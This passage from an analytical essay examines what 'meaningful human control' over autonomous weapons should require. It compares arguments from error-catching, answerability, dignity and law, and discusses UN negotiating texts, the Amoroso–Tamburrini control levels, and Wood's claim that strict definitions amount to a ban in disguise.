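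However, Turkey insisted at the United Nations that these words set no new legal standard. If so, either existing law already required control and human judgement, which would be a problem for Jensen, or the words add no obligation. Neither reading has prevailed because, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint, Russia and the United States argued that existing law was sufficient, while other states wanted new rules to close gaps in accountability.

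The most defensible reading is probably that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful, but need not do so each time the weapon selects a target. A commander can judge a whole class of attacks when setting the area, duration and types of target, though that judgement becomes unreliable if civilians then move into the area. In the target case, this reading supports a real check before each strike, because the law requires feasible precautions and a person can usually make such a check.

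### The four arguments applied to both cases

Many participants in the debate seem to want three things. A person should properly examine any strike that may kill people, nobody should have to approve each transmission against an incoming missile, and someone should prevent an automatic jammer from endangering nearby ships and aircraft. The table compares the four arguments with these aims.

| Argument | Target case | Jammer case | Where it departs from the aims |
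|---|---|---|---|
| Catching failures | Requires review as long as reviewers improve the results | Rarely requires approval, but may require limits near a busy strait | Lets software choose whom to kill once it outperforms people |
| Answerability | Requires someone with real influence to answer for each strike | The captain and the technicians can answer for limits set beforehand | Allows a commander to take responsibility for a list that nobody reviewed |
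| Dignity | Requires a person to consider each decision to kill people | Hardly applies | Gives little reason to protect bystanders from accidental jamming |
| Law | Requires feasible checks and a proportionality analysis; lawyers dispute who must perform it | Mostly requires constant care for civilians, since most jamming is not an attack | May let a machine do the analysis; makes the jammer's duties depend on what counts as an attack |

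None of the four arguments justifies exactly the desired set of interventions, and combining them does not solve the problem. If any one argument were enough to require intervention, a Patriot crew would have to consider the life of an enemy pilot who is seconds from dropping a bomb, because of the dignity argument. If intervention were required only when all four arguments supported it, better software could remove the requirement for human intervention in strikes on people.

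Rule-makers therefore have to decide how much weight each argument deserves, without guidance from the arguments themselves. People may also agree on a rule for incompatible reasons. Someone who cares only about accuracy and someone who cares only about dignity could both support human review of targets, but they would disagree if trials showed that the review made targeting less accurate.

### Results, presence or capacity?

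The disagreement about why human control matters also affects how people define it. A treaty or military manual could define control by its results, for example by allowing no more than two wrong targets in every 100. Armed forces can measure this, at least in exercises, and it fits the argument that people are needed to catch failures. But software with no human reviewer would meet this standard if it made one error in 100, and a team of people who made three would fail it, so a rule meant to guarantee human control would favour removing it.

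The wording of the CCW GGE on LAWS draft has a similar weakness. It says human judgement and control are "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law, so a government could reply that its weapon complies without them. The draft partly prevents this by also listing specific measures, such as a human legal assessment and a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

A rule could instead require a named officer to approve every strike. No machine can satisfy such a rule, and inspectors can check compliance from a log. But it permits rubber-stamping, since an officer could comply by approving a hundred targets with one button.

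This leaves a standard based on the capacity to intervene, which requires that the person have enough time, information and authority to recognise a mistake and stop it. The four abilities that Amoroso and colleagues require of reviewers are a standard of this kind. Such a standard fits the argument from answerability well, because it is fair to blame people for failing to do something only if they were able to do it.

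It is hard to say how much human review is enough. Twenty seconds is too short to establish who lives in a block of flats, and a week is probably plenty, but we can't derive an exact minimum from any of the arguments. What the reviewer can see also matters. One reviewer might have an hour but see only the software's label, while another has two minutes and live video. Under a ten-minute minimum, only the first review would count as adequate, although the second reviewer is more likely to notice that a supposed launcher is actually a crane.

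The expected-value test could set a threshold, such as the minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch for review to be worthwhile. But the standard would then depend on results again, and good enough software would again make the person unnecessary. A threshold that protects the human role regardless of results needs a different justification, and nobody has yet provided one that yields a number.

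A military manual may not need a precise justification for the review times it sets. Legislators can choose a speed limit of 50 km/h as a workable figure from a reasonable range, without a theory that 51 is wrong, and a manual could set review times the same way. But legislators can draw on decades of accident records. Almost no public data show how the time spent on each case affects errors in real targeting, so even the reasonable range for review times is largely guesswork.

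### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one standard. Adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels of control:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected |
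| 4 | Supervises and can abort an attack |
| 5 | Nothing after the planning or activation stage |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and level 5 would never be acceptable. States could agree on exceptions to the default that depend on the weapon's mission, its surroundings and its technology. For example, level 4 might be acceptable for a gun that defends a ship against missiles. A weapon that learns, or that searches an area for a long time, would need more control than one that does neither.

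Requiring states to give a reason for each exception is useful because other states can then dispute it. But some of the proposed rules don't fit the three roles well. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit in a footnote that defence against a sudden attack may require responses too fast for a person to follow. An operator whose veto comes too late cannot stop a failure and is likely to be blamed for it, which is what Elish means by a crumple zone. The better reason for the exception is that the gun fires at missiles in fairly predictable surroundings.

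The absolute rule against level 5 raises the opposite problem. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the MALD-J as an autonomous system that the United States already had in service by 2013. It is a decoy that flies a preprogrammed mission after an aircraft releases it, jamming enemy radars as it flies. If jamming a radar counts as attacking a target, the rule would forbid the MALD-J, although it injures nobody directly and people fix its route in advance.

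Amoroso and Tamburrini would also consider level 3 for targets that a force has already identified and mapped with reasonable certainty, because people made the real decision at the planning stage. The Minab school was on a list of such targets. The exception would reduce control over fixed sites, where an outdated record can look as certain as a current one.

The levels also describe who acts but not how carefully they do it. A reviewer who quickly picks ten targets from a list of twenty is at level 2, yet may know less about them than a level 3 reviewer who studies a single recommendation for an hour. Amoroso and Tamburrini address this separately, through training and systems that explain their output in terms people understand.

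### Is strict control a ban in disguise?

Wood argues on logical grounds that some definitions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". Some campaigners hold that autonomous weapons are permissible only under meaningful human control, which they define as human involvement in each individual attack. But an autonomous weapon is by definition one that can attack without such involvement. It follows from these definitions that nobody may ever use one autonomously, whatever tests show about its accuracy and however narrowly its users limit it.

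The reasoning is valid and shows that these campaigners cannot offer meaningful human control as a neutral position between supporters and opponents of a ban. The word "disguise" is less fair, because Wood himself notes that the same groups openly call for a ban and that Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for an explicit prohibition on systems that "inherently lack" meaningful human control, and says that the prohibition matters more than which term the text uses. A government could use the word "inherently" to argue that the prohibition does not cover a missile defence with a narrow field of fire and a trained crew.

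A rule is also not wrong merely because it amounts to a ban. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Wood's objection is strong because the strict definition would also cover the automatic missile defences that most people accept. Campaigners can answer it by exempting these defences, but they then have to explain why the exemption is acceptable, which again raises the question of what human control is for.

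If a definition of control is so loose that careful planning always satisfies it, a government can claim control over almost any weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this criticism of the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which locates control in the planning of an attack. They accept that the approach may work for known targets in mapped places. But it works badly for a weapon that circles for hours looking for targets, because civilians may arrive after planning ends and nobody can then respond.

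Those who favour an open term such as "meaningful" can reply that law rarely settles every case in advance. Drivers must take "reasonable" care, and attackers must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm. Lawyers apply these words without a formula, so the lack of an exact threshold is no reason to reject "meaningful" or "context-appropriate" control. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the "constructive ambiguity" of "meaningful human control" has helped states with different views to negotiate.

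Diplomats have made some use of this flexibility. A UN transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier wording of the expert group's report, but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), although they had not agreed on a definition of control.

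The comparison with "reasonable" answers the complaint that the term is vague, but it is only partly reassuring. Courts have applied "reasonable" to many road accidents and published their reasons, so drivers and insurers know roughly what it requires. Few targeting decisions reach a court, and much of the evidence is secret, so states can keep incompatible interpretations of "control" for years without anyone testing them.

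An open term for control would need a substitute for those courts, such as published military manuals or independent investigations of mistaken strikes. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft encouraged states to exchange their practices for reviewing new weapons, and said they should have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. Both measures could gradually give the term a clearer meaning. But the exchange would be voluntary, and in internal investigations each state would judge its own conduct by its own interpretation of the term.
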